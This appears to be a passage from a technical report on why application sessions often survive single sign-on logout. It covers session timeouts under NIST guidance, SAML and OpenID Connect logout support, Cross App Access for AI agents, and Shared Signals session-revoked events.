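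The broker's own session may also be self-contained. Duende Software says its IdentityServer cookie contains the user's identifiers and the list of applications she has signed in to. When the upstream identity provider sends a logout without that cookie, a broker built this way has no session record to delete and no list of applications to notify. IdentityServer can keep this information on the server instead, but the developer has to turn that on.

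Keycloak, which can also act as a broker, has failed to end its own sessions after an upstream logout. In *Logout at Spring Authorization Server doesn't terminate user session in Keycloak*, a user reported that the upstream session ended while Keycloak's stayed active. This is a single report and may reflect a configuration error. Red Hat confirmed a related flaw and fixed it in its product in 2021. If an administrator had set Keycloak to identify SAML users by an attribute instead of by NameID, a logout request from the external identity provider might not end the user's session. This probably happened because Keycloak stored the session under one identifier and searched for it under the other.

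Another Keycloak flaw has the opposite effect. Red Hat (2026) recorded in July that Keycloak accepts unsigned logout tokens if an administrator turns off signature validation for an upstream provider. An attacker who knows the issuer, the broker's client identifier and a user's upstream sub or sid could sign that user out or revoke their offline sessions. Administrators should therefore leave signature validation on, even if turning it off makes a failing logout appear to work.

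## How often applications end their sessions in practice

Two studies have tested what happens to application sessions when a user tries to shut out an intruder, and in both, most sessions stayed open. The studies mainly covered consumer services that accept Facebook login, and no one appears to have published a comparable test of business software. The best available evidence for business software is vendors' documentation of their own products and scattered reports from administrators.

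### Six remedies in 95 applications

For their 2018 study, Ghasemisharif and colleagues tested 29 websites and 66 iOS apps by hand. They chose the websites from a list of the 500 most popular and the apps from the top ten in categories such as dating, shopping and ride-sharing. They tested both the website and the app for some services, including Pinterest and Quora, so the sample covers fewer than 95 companies.

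The researchers created an account at each service through Facebook and used it normally. Then, acting as an intruder, they copied the user's Facebook cookie into a clean browser and used it to sign in to the service. Such theft was realistic at the time because the browser inside Facebook's iOS app sometimes sent the cookie unencrypted. Network staff at the researchers' university counted 5,729 exposed cookies on its wireless network between January and May 2017. Facebook fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it.

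With the intruder signed in, the researchers tried six remedies, repeating the attack before each one. They published detailed results for 15 applications.

| What the user did | Applications in which the intruder lost access |
|---|---|
| Logged out at Facebook | 4 of 15 |
| Logged out of the application | 0 of 15 |
| Changed the Facebook password | 9 of 15, and partly in 1 more |
| Set or changed a password at the application | 3 of the 10 that allowed it, and partly in 1 more |
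| Revoked the application's permission at Facebook | 7 of 15, and partly in 2 more |
| Ended all sessions in the application's settings | 0 of the 1 that offered it |

Of the 95 applications, 85 (89.5%) gave users no option to end their active sessions. In 71 of those 85, or 74.7% of the whole sample, none of the remedies shut the intruder out. Goodreads is the only one of the other ten applications that appears in the table.

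The figure of 71 may be slightly too low. Kayak let the intruder read part of the account whatever the user did, and Cartwheel supposedly responded to a remedy, but its row shows the intruder keeping access every time. In the ten applications with session controls, the user could reportedly shut the intruder out by changing the Facebook password and then ending all sessions at both Facebook and the application. At Goodreads, however, this kind of clean-up ended the intruder's session on the website but not in the phone app.

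According to the study's text, logging out at Facebook does not affect an intruder already connected to an application, but the detailed results show that it did in four apps (Get Down, Hookup, Wish and Geek). Hookup normally required a new Facebook authentication before granting access, which may explain its result. The researchers do not explain the other three. Logging out of the application itself never helped, presumably because the intruder had a separate session there.

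Changing the Facebook password worked most often, but the researchers assumed that the user had chosen the option to end existing sessions, which Facebook left open by default. Waiting for the intruder's session to expire would rarely have helped, since only five of the websites had sessions short enough to hinder the intruder.

Users were also unlikely to notice the problem, because none of the 95 applications alerted them to other active sessions and only the ten with session controls displayed a list of sessions.

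An intruder could also set up a way to regain access after losing the session. The researchers found that on 22 of the 29 websites, an intruder could keep long-term access by changing the account's email address and password. On five, an intruder could link a second Facebook account to the victim's account and sign in through that. Ending every session would not block either method, and the single sign-off proposal would not block the second.

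### Revoked permissions on 470 websites

Four years later, Ghasemisharif, Kanich and Polakis automated one of these tests in *Towards Automated Auditing for Account and Session Management Flaws*. Their program, SAAT, searched the 100,000 highest-ranked websites on a public list, started a Facebook login at 2,689 of them and completed it at 1,900.

For the revocation test, the program signed in to each website through Facebook and saved the website's cookies. It then withdrew the website's permission at Facebook. Each day for the next ten days, it presented the saved cookies and checked whether the login page still showed signs of a signed-in user, such as the account holder's name. In a separate run, the researchers left the permission in place to identify sessions that would have ended anyway.

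| Result | Websites |
|---|---|
| Processed in both runs | 1,107 |
| Showed a detectable difference between signed in and signed out | 470 |
| Signed the user out after the revocation | 68 |
| Of those 68, signed out because the cookie had expired | 60 |
| Of those 68, signed out because of the revocation | 8 |
| Still accepted the cookies ten days later | 318 |

Eight of 470 is 1.7%, and 318 of 470 is just under 68%, which the researchers report as 67%. The other 84 websites are in neither group. Their cookies may have expired later in the ten days, but the researchers do not say so.

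The smaller figure, eight of 470 websites, is uncertain. When the researchers compared the program's results with screenshots, they found a false-positive rate of 3%. At that rate, about 14 of the 470 websites would be false positives, more than the eight counted. The researchers checked the results by hand, which should have removed many of these errors. Even without such errors, a random sample of this size would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.9% to 3.3%. The sample was not random, because the program could not judge 637 of the 1,107 websites, and those may behave differently.

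The larger figure also needs careful interpretation, because the program tested whether a website still recognised the user, not what the old cookie allowed. Some websites may have displayed the user's name but asked for a password before a purchase. Still, correcting for these problems could not plausibly raise 1.7% to a large share.

Facebook's software development kit can check regularly whether an access token is still valid. Of the 470 websites, 196 had started the kit in their pages. Ghasemisharif and colleagues write that none of these 196 logged the user out correctly, but they also write that two of the eight successful websites had started the kit. Under either count, the kit made little difference, because the developer still has to write code that ends the session when the token is no longer valid.

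Expiry ended far more sessions than revocation did. In a longer test of 424 websites, 52% had stopped accepting their cookies 40 days after login, but 179 (42%) still accepted them after 70 days.

The researchers also repeated the revocation test by hand with Google and Apple as identity providers, using 50 websites for each, 91 different ones in all. The results matched those for Facebook, so the failure appears to lie mainly with the websites. Only 0.8% of the websites that SAAT tested had fully enabled forced re-authentication.

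### What this means for company logout

Neither study tested whether applications act on a logout message. OpenID Connect's logout specifications were still drafts when the first study appeared. SAML's logout protocol was much older, but the researchers were studying Facebook login. The results of both studies therefore show how often applications detect a change at the identity provider by checking for it themselves. An application could fail the 2022 test and still end its session immediately after receiving a valid logout token.

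Revoking a permission also has a different purpose from company logout. A user who withdraws a website's access to their Facebook account may only want to stop sharing data, so a website that has its own account for that user can reasonably keep them signed in. The researchers count this as a failure because they are concerned with stolen accounts, where the user wants everyone shut out. When a company disables an employee's account, the intention is much clearer, and the application has less reason to keep the session open.

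Business software might perform better, because a large customer can require logout support before buying and its administrators can configure and test it. But it might perform just as badly if customers ask only for sign-in. The studies don't show which is more likely, so an organisation cannot assume that the 1.7% or the 74.7% applies to its own applications.

They do support the narrower conclusion that, without a logout message, very few applications detect a change at the identity provider, and many keep their sessions open for weeks. An administrator should therefore assume that an application session remains open unless a test has shown otherwise.

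### Newer measurements

The closest recent measurement concerns password changes, not single sign-on. In *An Analysis of the Security, Usability, and Automation Capabilities*, Krause, Suray and colleagues (2025) examined how popular websites let users change their passwords. They created accounts on 111 websites between September 2024 and February 2025, and two researchers separately went through the password-change process on each site.

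Krause and colleagues found that eight of 96 websites told users that changing the password would end all sessions. The count is based on what the websites announced, so it could miss some that ended sessions silently and include others that did not end them as announced. They also left out services that require a subscription, which excludes much business software. The result suggests that ending every session is uncommon even after a password change, when users have a clear security reason to want it.

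Larger studies of single sign-on have looked at questions other than logout. *SSO-Monitor* (2023) describes a system that completed 2,811 automated logins, which would have been a good starting point for a logout test. The paper instead analyzes the security of the parameters that websites use at sign-in and the privacy effects of websites that log users in without their knowledge.

### What identity providers can send

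A logout message works only if the identity provider can send it, the application can act on it, and someone has configured logout between them. Logout can therefore be off even when both products support it.

The OpenID Foundation tests identity providers for conformance with its logout specifications. Its *Certified OpenID Providers for Logout Profiles* lists products from 22 organisations and individual developers, and is recent enough to include authentik 2026.8.0. Keycloak is the only one of six major identity providers on the list. However, certification is voluntary, and Auth0, which is not listed, states in its documentation that it sends back-channel logout messages.

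The table shows what was established from documentation and certification records as of October 2026. "Can send" means the product is able to send, whether or not it does so by default. A product marked "Not checked" may or may not have the feature.

| Identity provider | OpenID Connect front channel | OpenID Connect back channel | SAML single logout | OpenID logout certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
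| Microsoft Entra ID | can send | no official statement found | can send, through the browser | not listed |
| Google | not checked | not checked | not checked | not listed |
| Okta | not checked | not checked | not checked | not listed |
| Auth0 | not checked | can send | not checked | not listed |
| Keycloak | can send | can send | not checked | version 18.0.0 |
| Ping Identity | not checked | can send (Advanced Identity Cloud) | can send (PingFederate) | not listed |

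A "can send" entry for OpenID Connect does not mean that logout works by default, because someone still has to register each application's logout address. For SAML, Microsoft's documentation for its cloud in China, as of August 2026, tells administrators to register a logout address for each application in Entra ID. Applications in Microsoft's gallery of ready-made connections can come with the address already filled in.

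Entra ID sends SAML logout messages only by redirecting the browser, so a payroll server that is down could interrupt the logout, as in the redirect chain described earlier. According to Microsoft's *Single Sign-Out SAML Protocol*, when one application starts a logout, Entra ID notifies the others in the usual SAML way. But it ignores the NameID in the request, which identity providers normally use to match the request to a session. If several users are signed in, it prompts the person at the browser to choose a session.

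Front-channel logout is of little use to an administrator trying to end a user's sessions from another computer. In *Front-channel logout URL not being called*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Faulkner reported that he had registered a logout address and then tried revoking the user's sessions, signing the user out everywhere and disabling the account. Entra ID did not appear to call the address after any of these actions. A Microsoft employee replied in December 2023 that the address is for single sign-out when users clear their own session.

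Back-channel logout would avoid that problem, but the evidence on whether Entra ID supports it is poor. In *Entra Back-Channel logout support*, Aaron B (2025) asked how to sign disabled users out of his company's internal applications and received no answer on the page. A separate reply on Microsoft's forum suggests that Entra ID can use either channel, but it says Entra ID contacts each application's end_session_endpoint, which is actually the identity provider's own logout address. Administrators who need back-channel logout should confirm support with Microsoft before relying on it.

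authentik, an open-source identity provider, can send both front-channel and back-channel logout messages. But by default, when a user logs out through an application, authentik ends only that application's session. The user's authentik session and sessions in other applications stay open unless an administrator enables full single logout.

### What business applications can receive

An application may accept SAML sign-ins but not support SAML logout. *Azure AD defaults to SAML Logout, but not all apps support that* (2021), a post on a personal blog, gives Google Workspace and Cloud Identity as examples. An administrator could enter a sign-out address, but Google sent the browser there without a logout request. If the address was Entra ID's SAML endpoint, the user saw an error. The post recommends using an address for an older protocol, WS-Federation, which avoids the error but does not enable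 Google to receive SAML logout requests. Google may have changed its products since 2021.

Other products can send a logout request but have had trouble specifying which user or session it applies to. Grafana Labs' *OAuth and SAML session handling improvements* (2025) describes this problem in Grafana, which companies use to display monitoring data. Older versions used the wrong value as the NameID and left out the SessionIndex, so logging out of Grafana might log a user out of every application. Version 11.5 fixed this in January 2025 with a preview feature that administrators had to turn on.

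Akamai's service for remote access to company applications can send signed SAML logout requests, but only for connections of the type "Third Party SAML", according to Akamai's *SAML Logout for third-party SAML IdP*. In the release described, the feature does not work with the dedicated connection types for Okta, PingOne, OneLogin, Google or Azure AD. Two customers of the same identity provider could therefore get different results if their administrators chose different connection types.

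How the user signed in can also matter. In *Portal for ArcGIS 11.2 SAML login*, a user of the mapping software reported that Portal passed on a logout only for people who had signed in to it directly. People who had signed in through another application that used Portal for sign-in saw an error window, and Portal did not pass on the logout. This is one user's report, but it shows why a single successful test may not cover everyone.

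Developers can often add logout support without writing it themselves. The OpenID Foundation's *Certified OpenID Connect Implementations* shows that mod_auth_openidc, a sign-in module for the Apache web server, has passed tests for receiving both front-channel and back-channel logout. The older release 2.4.4 had passed only the front-channel test, so an organisation checking its software for OpenID Connect logout support also needs to check the version.

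Administrators may still have to turn on single logout. Switch, which runs a shared login service for Swiss universities, shows the standard configuration of Shibboleth's application software with local logout only. To include an application in single logout, an administrator must change that setting and publish the application's logout address. For the identity provider, Japan's National Institute of Informatics tells universities to add logout addresses to Shibboleth's metadata by hand and to turn on the record of which applications each user has opened.

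Suppose an employee uses 20 applications and each has a 90% chance of ending its session correctly. If failures are independent, the chance that all 20 sessions end is about 12%. In a real company the failures would probably be related, because several applications may share the same software or administrator. Even then, one application without a logout address would leave a session open.

### Why support is weak

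To support logout, an application's developer has to build the session index and test it with several identity providers, but the customer's security staff get most of the benefit. A customer evaluating the product will try sign-in on the first day and might never test whether a remote logout ends an old session. Missing logout support also causes no visible problem until someone needs it, whereas nobody can use the application until sign-in works.

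Certification also reflects the priority given to sign-in over logout. Authelia's *We are now OpenID Certified™* announced that the open-source identity provider had passed the OpenID Foundation's tests for sign-in. Its developers said they would seek certification for front-channel and back-channel logout as soon as they had built the necessary features. A customer who saw only the word "certified" could easily assume that it covered logout.

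Liferay, whose software companies use to build websites and portals, does not start a single logout when one of its sessions times out, because the user could lose unsaved work on another site. The University of Illinois gives much the same reason. Liferay suggests forced authentication when the user returns instead. Liferay is defending its own default, but the risk is real, and users are likely to report lost work sooner than a session that stayed open unnoticed.

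Application owners may also dislike losing control of what the user sees. Internet2's working group warned that an application must be prepared for this when an identity provider uses redirects for logout. If another company's server then fails, the user may blame the application where they clicked the logout button.

Consumer services face commercial pressure mainly to keep people signed in, because each forced login gives a visitor another chance to leave. Ghasemisharif and colleagues observed in 2018 that operators have an incentive to make logging in as painless as possible. Business applications depend less on casual visitors, but their users also complain about repeated logins.

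Zluri, which sells software for managing employees' access, claims that single sign-on handles only the login and that everything afterwards is outside its scope. The claim helps make the case for buying a separate product. It describes many installations accurately, but SAML and OpenID Connect both define logout messages, so the limit comes from products and settings as much as from the design of single sign-on.

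Ghasemisharif and colleagues proposed in 2022 that identity providers continuously test applications and either block those with serious flaws or publish reports about them. Testing would have to be regular because websites change quickly. Within 50 days, 119 of the websites they were tracking had dropped Facebook login. Blocking an application would also lock out the provider's own users, so publishing the results seems more realistic. Business customers could use the reports to choose software, which would give developers a commercial reason to make logout work.

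## How long a session lasts when no logout message arrives

If an application never receives a logout message, or fails to act on one, its session continues until a time limit ends it. According to Janssen Project's *IDP versus RP session*, an application sends the browser back to the identity provider only when the application's own cookie is missing, so the provider may have no opportunity to refuse access before the session ends.

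### Idle timeouts and absolute limits

An idle timeout restarts with each new request, but an absolute lifetime keeps running regardless of activity. NIST calls these the inactivity timeout and the overall timeout, and under its rules a successful reauthentication resets both.

Suppose the employee and an AI agent each sign in to the expenses application at 09:00. She works until 17:30 without a break of more than an hour. The agent checks for new claims every minute, day and night. The table shows when each session ends.

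| Limits in the application | Employee | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| One hour idle, no absolute limit | 18:30 | never |
| 24 hours absolute, no idle limit | 09:00 next day | 09:00 next day |
| Both | 18:30 | 09:00 next day |

The idle timeout works well for a person, who eventually stops sending requests. It has no effect on the agent, whose longest gap between requests is one minute, so only the absolute limit can end its session. Even a harmless web page that refreshes itself in a forgotten tab can prevent the idle timeout if the application counts those requests as activity.

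A "24-hour session" in a product's settings can mean either kind of limit. Some applications extend the session by another full period whenever a request arrives, so the session of the agent in this example would never end. Vendors choose their own defaults, so an administrator has to look up both limits for each application and check whether its phone app has different limits.

The server must also enforce the limit itself. A cookie can carry an expiry date, but only the browser acts on it, and a program with a copy of the cookie can ignore it. NIST lets applications use the date to clear out old cookies but forbids them to rely on it to enforce timeouts.

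### How much time is left

If an application session has an absolute lifetime L and is of age a when the administrator ends the identity-provider session, it has L − a left. For example, a 24-hour session that is six hours old lasts another 18 hours.

The administrator usually doesn't know how old each session is. If every age from zero to L is equally likely, the average session has L/2 left, or 12 hours in this case. But the intruder or agent keeps some access until the last session expires. With many sessions, at least one is probably almost new, so some access will probably last nearly the full 24 hours.

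The chance that one session has at most x hours left is x/L. For n independent sessions, the chance that all of them have at most x hours left is (x/L)ⁿ. The expected value of the longest remainder follows from this:

```
expected longest remainder
    = integral from 0 to L of (1 - (x/L)^n) dx
    = nL / (n + 1)
```

For 12 sessions of 24 hours, the expected longest remainder is 12 × 24 / 13, or about 22 hours. The chance that at least one session lasts more than 20 hours is 89%, and the chance that all 12 end within 12 hours is 1 in 4,096. Using fewer applications helps little, since the expected longest remainder for six sessions is still almost 21 hours. Halving the session lifetime to 12 hours halves the expected longest remainder for 12 sessions to about 11 hours.

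The formula assumes that all the sessions have the same absolute lifetime, that they started at unrelated times, and that nobody opens or renews one after the cut-off. An agent that signs in again whenever a session expires may come close to meeting these assumptions. An employee who opens all 12 applications at 9:00 breaks the second one, because her sessions all start together. At 10:30 each has 22.5 hours left, and at 17:00 each has 16.

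Unequal lifetimes matter more. If eleven sessions last an hour and the twelfth lasts 30 days, the last session ends on average about 15 days after the cut-off. The safest figure for emergency planning is the longest lifetime among the applications, because a session may have started just before the cut-off.

### NIST's limits

NIST SP 800-63C-4, the federation volume of NIST's guidelines, published in July 2025, treats the sessions at the identity provider and the application as separate. It requires the identity provider to give the application any information it has about how recently the user authenticated, and recommends letting the application request a fresh authentication. In NIST's example, a user signs in at the identity provider and opens an application 30 minutes later. The application receives the age of the authentication and determines whether it is recent enough.

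An application that ignores this information can keep a user signed in longer than intended. Suppose the identity-provider session lasts 12 hours and the application session lasts 24. An employee who enters her password at 09:00 can open the application at 20:59 without entering it again and stay signed in until 20:59 the next day, almost 36 hours after she last authenticated. If the application counted its 24 hours from when she authenticated, her session would end at 09:00 the next day.

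The companion volume, SP 800-63B-4, also dated July 2025, limits how long a session may last without reauthentication. The limits depend on the authentication assurance level (AAL), a measure of how strong the sign-in is. The table follows the wording in NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels*.

| Level | Absolute limit | Idle limit |
|---|---|---|
| AAL1, basic confidence | should be no more than 30 days | optional |
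| AAL2, two factors | should be no more than 24 hours | should be no more than 1 hour |
| AAL3, a protected cryptographic key plus a second factor | must be no more than 12 hours | should be no more than 15 minutes |

NIST requires a definite limit on total session length at every assurance level, but it sets a mandatory maximum for that limit only at AAL3. An earlier edition, which OpenID Foundation Japan hosts as *Authenticator Assurance Levels*, also set mandatory limits at AAL2 of 12 hours overall and 30 minutes idle. NIST now recommends AAL2 maximums of 24 hours overall and one hour idle, but doesn't require them.

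Many consumer websites exceed even the most lenient of these limits, judging by the longer cookie test that Ghasemisharif, Kanich and Polakis ran.

NIST designed reauthentication to confirm that the user is still present and hasn't, for example, walked away from an open session. It confirms this less reliably when an agent is using the session. At AAL2, after an idle timeout, an application may accept a password together with the existing session secret, without a second factor, so an agent that stores the password could continue with no person present. At AAL3, the user has to repeat the full authentication.

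### Confusing an ID token's expiry with the session's

An application session can continue after its ID token expires, though people often assume it ends then. An administrator who shortens ID tokens from one hour to five minutes does not shorten a 24-hour application session. It is also a mistake for a developer to copy the token's expiry into the session. With the specification's sample token, the application would then send users back to the identity provider every 17 minutes.

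Developers of SAML software have also confused assertion expiry with session duration. Zandbelt (2009), in *SAML 2.0 assertion expiry vs. session duration*, pointed out that SimpleSAMLphp had a setting called session.duration but used its value as the assertion's expiry time. An administrator who set it to eight hours would have extended the assertion's general validity without limiting the application session. SAML has a different attribute for limiting the session, SessionNotOnOrAfter.

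Access tokens can cause a related mistake. NIST forbids an application to extend a session just because it can still fetch the user's profile.

### A limit suggested by the identity provider

With SessionNotOnOrAfter, a SAML identity provider can include a session's end time in the assertion that starts it:

```
<AuthnStatement AuthnInstant="2026-10-07T10:00:00Z"
    SessionIndex="employee-session-42"
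    SessionNotOnOrAfter="2026-10-07T18:00:00Z">
```

If an assertion sets a session end time of 18:00, the application should discard its session then, however active it is, unless the user goes through single sign-on again. If the assertion contains several end times, the application should follow the nearest one.

This rule is easy to miss. Philpott (2009), in *Potential Errata: Core description of SessionNotOnOrAfter insufficient?*, told the SAML committee that some developers thought SessionNotOnOrAfter applied only to the identity provider's own session. The core specification, which he quoted, mentions only that session. The instruction to applications is a "should" in the separate profiles document. In 2015, someone asked on a SAML mailing list whether the attribute sets an absolute limit on the application's session. Scott, a contributor, replied, "Insofar as an SP is willing to listen,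 yes."

Some products have not followed this limit. CA Technologies (2012) warned customers that SiteMinder, its access-management software, used its own timeouts instead when it acted as the relying application, though the product may have changed since. GitLab's *SAML SSO support for session timeout attribute* is a feature request for the software development platform to observe the limit and check with the identity provider when it expires.

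The identity provider also has to send SessionNotOnOrAfter. In *How to access session timeout in SAML response?*, a developer who wanted to follow customers' session policies found that a response from Okta did not include it. The post is undated and describes one test organisation, so administrators should inspect a current assertion from their own provider.

The identity provider sets the session's end time at sign-in, even when both sides fully support the attribute. If an administrator discovers a theft at 10:30, the provider cannot change the 18:00 end time in an assertion it has already sent. The attribute therefore limits how long the session can be misused but can't end it early.

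### Limits requested by the application

The core OpenID Connect specification has no equivalent of SessionNotOnOrAfter. Instead, the application can limit the age of the authentication with max_age and read the time of that authentication from auth_time in the ID token. An application that wants a new authentication every 12 hours could store auth_time with the session and run this check on each request:

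```
if now - auth_time > 43200:
    redirect the browser to the identity provider
    with max_age=43200
```

Suppose the employee entered her password at 08:00 and is still using the application at 20:01. The application sends her browser to the identity provider, which must ask her to authenticate again because more than 43,200 seconds have passed. The new ID token contains the time of this second login, and the application can continue.

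The application also has to check auth_time in the new token, because its request travels through the browser and whoever controls the browser could remove max_age from the URL. The identity provider would then return a token based on the old authentication. NIST makes the application responsible for deciding whether the user has met its reauthentication requirements.

An application can use a silent re-check with prompt=none to find out whether the identity-provider session is still active. For example, it could limit its own session to 30 minutes and then redirect the whole page to the identity provider, which returns a code only if the identity-provider session is still active. If an administrator ends that session at 10:30, the application session ends by 11:00, even without a logout message. Running the same check in a hidden frame can fail in browsers that block third-party cookies.

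Silent re-checks also help against a stolen application cookie. A thief who has only that cookie can't renew the session, because the re-check requires the identity provider's own cookie. An agent that works through a full browser has both cookies, so it passes every re-check until someone ends the identity-provider session.

Silent re-checks can also keep that session alive. If the identity provider counts each one as activity, an application that checks every 30 minutes on behalf of a busy agent will keep resetting the provider's one-hour idle timeout. The identity provider therefore needs an absolute limit too.

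### Renewing an agent's access at the identity provider

An agent that calls APIs directly may have no browser to redirect, and its access depends on tokens. When one application connects to another in the usual way, the second application issues the tokens, including any refresh token. This connection isn't visible to the identity provider, so the provider can't refuse to renew it.

Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, propose routing these connections through the identity provider. Their design also has a less formal name, Cross App Access. It is a working draft of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, and the May 2026 version is the fourth revision. Suppose the employee's AI agent needs to read messages in the company's chat application:

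1. The employee signs in to the agent through the identity provider, and the agent receives an ID token. It may also receive a refresh token.
2. The agent sends one of these tokens to the identity provider and asks for access to the chat application.
3. The identity provider checks the administrator's policy. If the policy allows the access, it returns a short-lived signed grant that names the employee, the agent and the chat application's authorization server, which issues that application's tokens.
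4. The agent presents the grant to that server, which checks it, applies its own policy and returns an access token.
5. When the access token expires, the agent presents the grant again or, if the grant has also expired, returns to the identity provider for a new one.

The employee doesn't have to approve the connection at the chat application, because the administrator has already decided what the agent may do. The chat application can still reject the grant, and it sets how long its access token lasts.

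Parecki and colleagues write that the chat application's server "SHOULD NOT" return a refresh token, since the grant takes its place. The identity provider can therefore approve or refuse each renewal. If it refuses at 10:30, the agent can still use its current access token and reuse its current grant, but not beyond their combined lifetimes.

Those lifetimes determine how useful the design is in an emergency. In the draft's examples, the identity provider's response gives the grant a lifetime of 300 seconds, and the access token lasts 24 hours. An agent that presented its grant just before it expired could keep access for almost 24 hours and five minutes after the cut-off. With a ten-minute access token, the maximum would be 15 minutes. The examples are only illustrations, and the one about an AI agent is inconsistent, since the signed grant expires after 60 seconds but the response gives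 300.

The agent may still hold a refresh token from the identity provider, which it can use to obtain new grants. For applications that use SAML, Parecki and colleagues recommend requesting this token with offline_access, and an ordinary logout normally leaves such tokens valid. Ending the browser session may therefore not be enough, so an administrator must make sure that the identity provider refuses the token or denies the agent by policy.

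The design covers only access through APIs, so it doesn't affect an agent that uses a website with a session cookie. If an application doesn't support the grant, Parecki and colleagues allow the agent to use an ordinary connection that the employee approves. That application may then issue its own refresh token, which the identity provider doesn't control. *Build Secure Agent-to-App Connections with Cross App Access (XAA)*, an undated thread on Okta's developer forum, describes Okta's support for applications that accept these grants as still in beta.

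A separate IETF draft, *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration*, would let a server tell an application when its refresh token and the user's authorization expire. This would help the application plan renewals, but the draft doesn't limit how long either can last. A 2026 reply to a reviewer, *Re: review of draft-ietf-oauth-refresh-token-expiration-00.txt*, confirms that a server following the draft can still issue tokens that never expire.

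### The cost of shorter sessions

Shorter sessions leave an intruder or a malfunctioning agent less time, but they make applications depend more on the identity provider. If session ages are evenly spread, the share of sessions that come up for renewal during an outage is the outage's length divided by the session lifetime. The table compares this share for a 30-minute outage with the expected longest time remaining among 12 sessions.

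| Session lifetime | Expected longest remainder | Sessions that expire during the outage |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 28 minutes | all |
| 1 hour | 55 minutes | 50% |
| 12 hours | 11 hours | 4% |
| 24 hours | 22 hours | 2% |

An application could allow a grace period of, say, one hour when the identity provider doesn't respond, while still ending the session at once if the provider refuses. This would keep most users signed in during a short outage. But it would also give an intruder an extra hour if the outage coincided with the attack, so it may be better to leave the grace period out of payroll and similar systems.

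More frequent renewal also adds traffic. An employee with 12 applications and one-hour sessions needs up to 96 renewals in an eight-hour day. For 10,000 employees, that is up to 960,000 renewals, or about 33 per second. Most would be silent, because the identity-provider session mainly determines how often people must enter a password. A company can therefore shorten application sessions considerably without asking for many more passwords.

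Even a silent redirect can lose a half-finished form. An application can save drafts or warn the user before the session expires, which NIST permits. It can also keep a longer session for reading and require recent authentication only for risky actions.

Agents change this balance because software can renew a token every ten minutes without annoying anyone. There is little reason to give an agent a 24-hour access token if the identity provider can handle the traffic. Requiring a person to authenticate again is more disruptive, because an agent working overnight would stop at the time limit and wait until morning. That delay may be worth accepting for payments, but for routine work such as sorting receipts, renewal under the administrator's policy is probably enough.

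## Other signals that can end an application session

An identity provider or a security team often learns that something is wrong with an account long before its application sessions expire. Besides sending OpenID Connect or SAML logout messages, it can send applications security events, ask them to revoke all of a user's tokens, or disable the account. Many applications also have their own administrative interface for ending sessions.

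### Setting up an event stream

The Shared Signals Framework is an OpenID Foundation standard for sending security notices between services. In September 2025, the foundation approved the final versions of the framework and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), which defines the session-revoked event. Tulshibagwale (2025), a co-author of the specifications, writes in *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications!* that they took more than six years of work.

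The framework calls the sender of events a transmitter and the recipient a receiver. Here the identity provider is the transmitter and the expenses application the receiver. In Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues (2025), in *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0*, the receiver does most of the setting up:

1. The application reads the provider's configuration at a fixed address, /.well-known/ssf-configuration.
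2. It asks the provider to create a stream and lists the events and the delivery method it wants.
3. The provider returns a stream identifier and the list of events it will deliver.
4. If the provider includes no users by default, the application adds the ones it wants to hear about.
5. The application requests a verification event to test the connection.

The list in step 3 can be shorter than the one in step 2. In the specification's sample exchange, the application requests three types of event and gets two. A developer who ignores the reply could wait indefinitely for session-revoked events that the provider never agreed to send. Similarly, in step 4, a provider may ignore a request to add a user and still report success.

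A working stream can also stop because of inactivity if the provider sets a timeout. When the provider delivers events by calling the application, those deliveries do not count as activity, so an application that only receives events may lose its stream unless it contacts the provider from time to time. The provider should hold events while a stream is paused, though it may drop some, and it holds none for a disabled stream.

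### A session-revoked event

Suppose a security rule at the identity provider detects that the employee's account has signed in from two distant countries within an hour. The provider ends her sessions and sends the expenses application this event, modelled on the examples in Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.net",
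  "aud": "https://expenses.example.com/events",
  "iat": 1790000005,
  "jti": "signal-7f3a",
  "txn": "incident-318",
  "sub_id": {
    "format": "iss_sub",
    "iss": "https://login.example.net",
    "sub": "employee-1042"
  },
  "events": {
    "https://schemas.openid.net/secevent/caep/event-type/session-revoked": {
      "reason_admin": {"en": "Sign-ins from two distant countries"},
      "initiating_entity": "policy",
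      "event_timestamp": 1790000000
    }
  }
}
```

The event resembles a logout token, but several claims differ.

| Claim | Logout token | Session-revoked event |
|---|---|---|
| iss | the identity provider | the transmitter, which must match the stream's configuration |
| aud | the application | the receiver |
| iat and jti | time of issue and unique identifier | the same |
| sub and sid | at least one of them | sub forbidden at the top level; sub_id identifies the subject |
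| exp | required | forbidden |
| txn | not defined | recommended; links events that have the same cause |
| events | a fixed name with empty braces | the event's name, with optional time, initiator and reasons |
| Type in the header | "logout+jwt", recommended | "secevent+jwt", required |

Tulshibagwale and colleagues forbid the exp (expiration time) claim so that receivers don't confuse an event with another kind of token. An event describes something that happened at a particular time, so it is still true if it arrives late. But without exp, the application has no expiry time it can use to reject an old copy.

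The optional event_timestamp helps here because it must give the time of the revocation itself. Suppose the provider revokes the sessions at 10:30, but a fault stops it from issuing the event until 10:50. The employee changes her password and signs in again at 10:45. If the application ends every session whose authentication predates iat (10:50), it signs her out a second time. If it uses event_timestamp (10:30) instead, it ends the intruder's session without ending her new one.

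### Naming a user, a session or a device

The sub_id claim can identify a user by email address, or by issuer and user identifier as in the example. It can also identify one session by an identifier that both sides recognise. A "complex" subject combines several identifiers, and the revocation applies to every session that matches the combination. If an employee's laptop is stolen, the provider could name her and that device, which would leave her phone signed in. This works only if the application recorded which device opened each session.

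A provider can declare parts of a complex subject critical. If the application cannot process a critical part, it must discard the event. Otherwise, it must make its best effort to process the whole subject. If the provider declares the device critical and the expenses application keeps no device records, the application discards the event and the thief stays signed in. If the device is not critical, the application might end all the employee's sessions, which is safer after a theft than ending too few.

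*CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, July 2026 draft) requires vendors to support email addresses and issuer-and-user pairs as identifiers. It requires opaque identifiers, the format that Cappalli and Tulshibagwale use for sessions in their examples, only for the verification event. A customer therefore can't assume that two compliant products can end one of a user's sessions and leave the others open.

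An event's subject in the framework can be a "robotic" principal as well as a human one, so a provider can identify an AI agent that has its own account. If the agent uses an employee's account instead, an event that names the account applies to both the agent and the employee.

### Pushed and polled events

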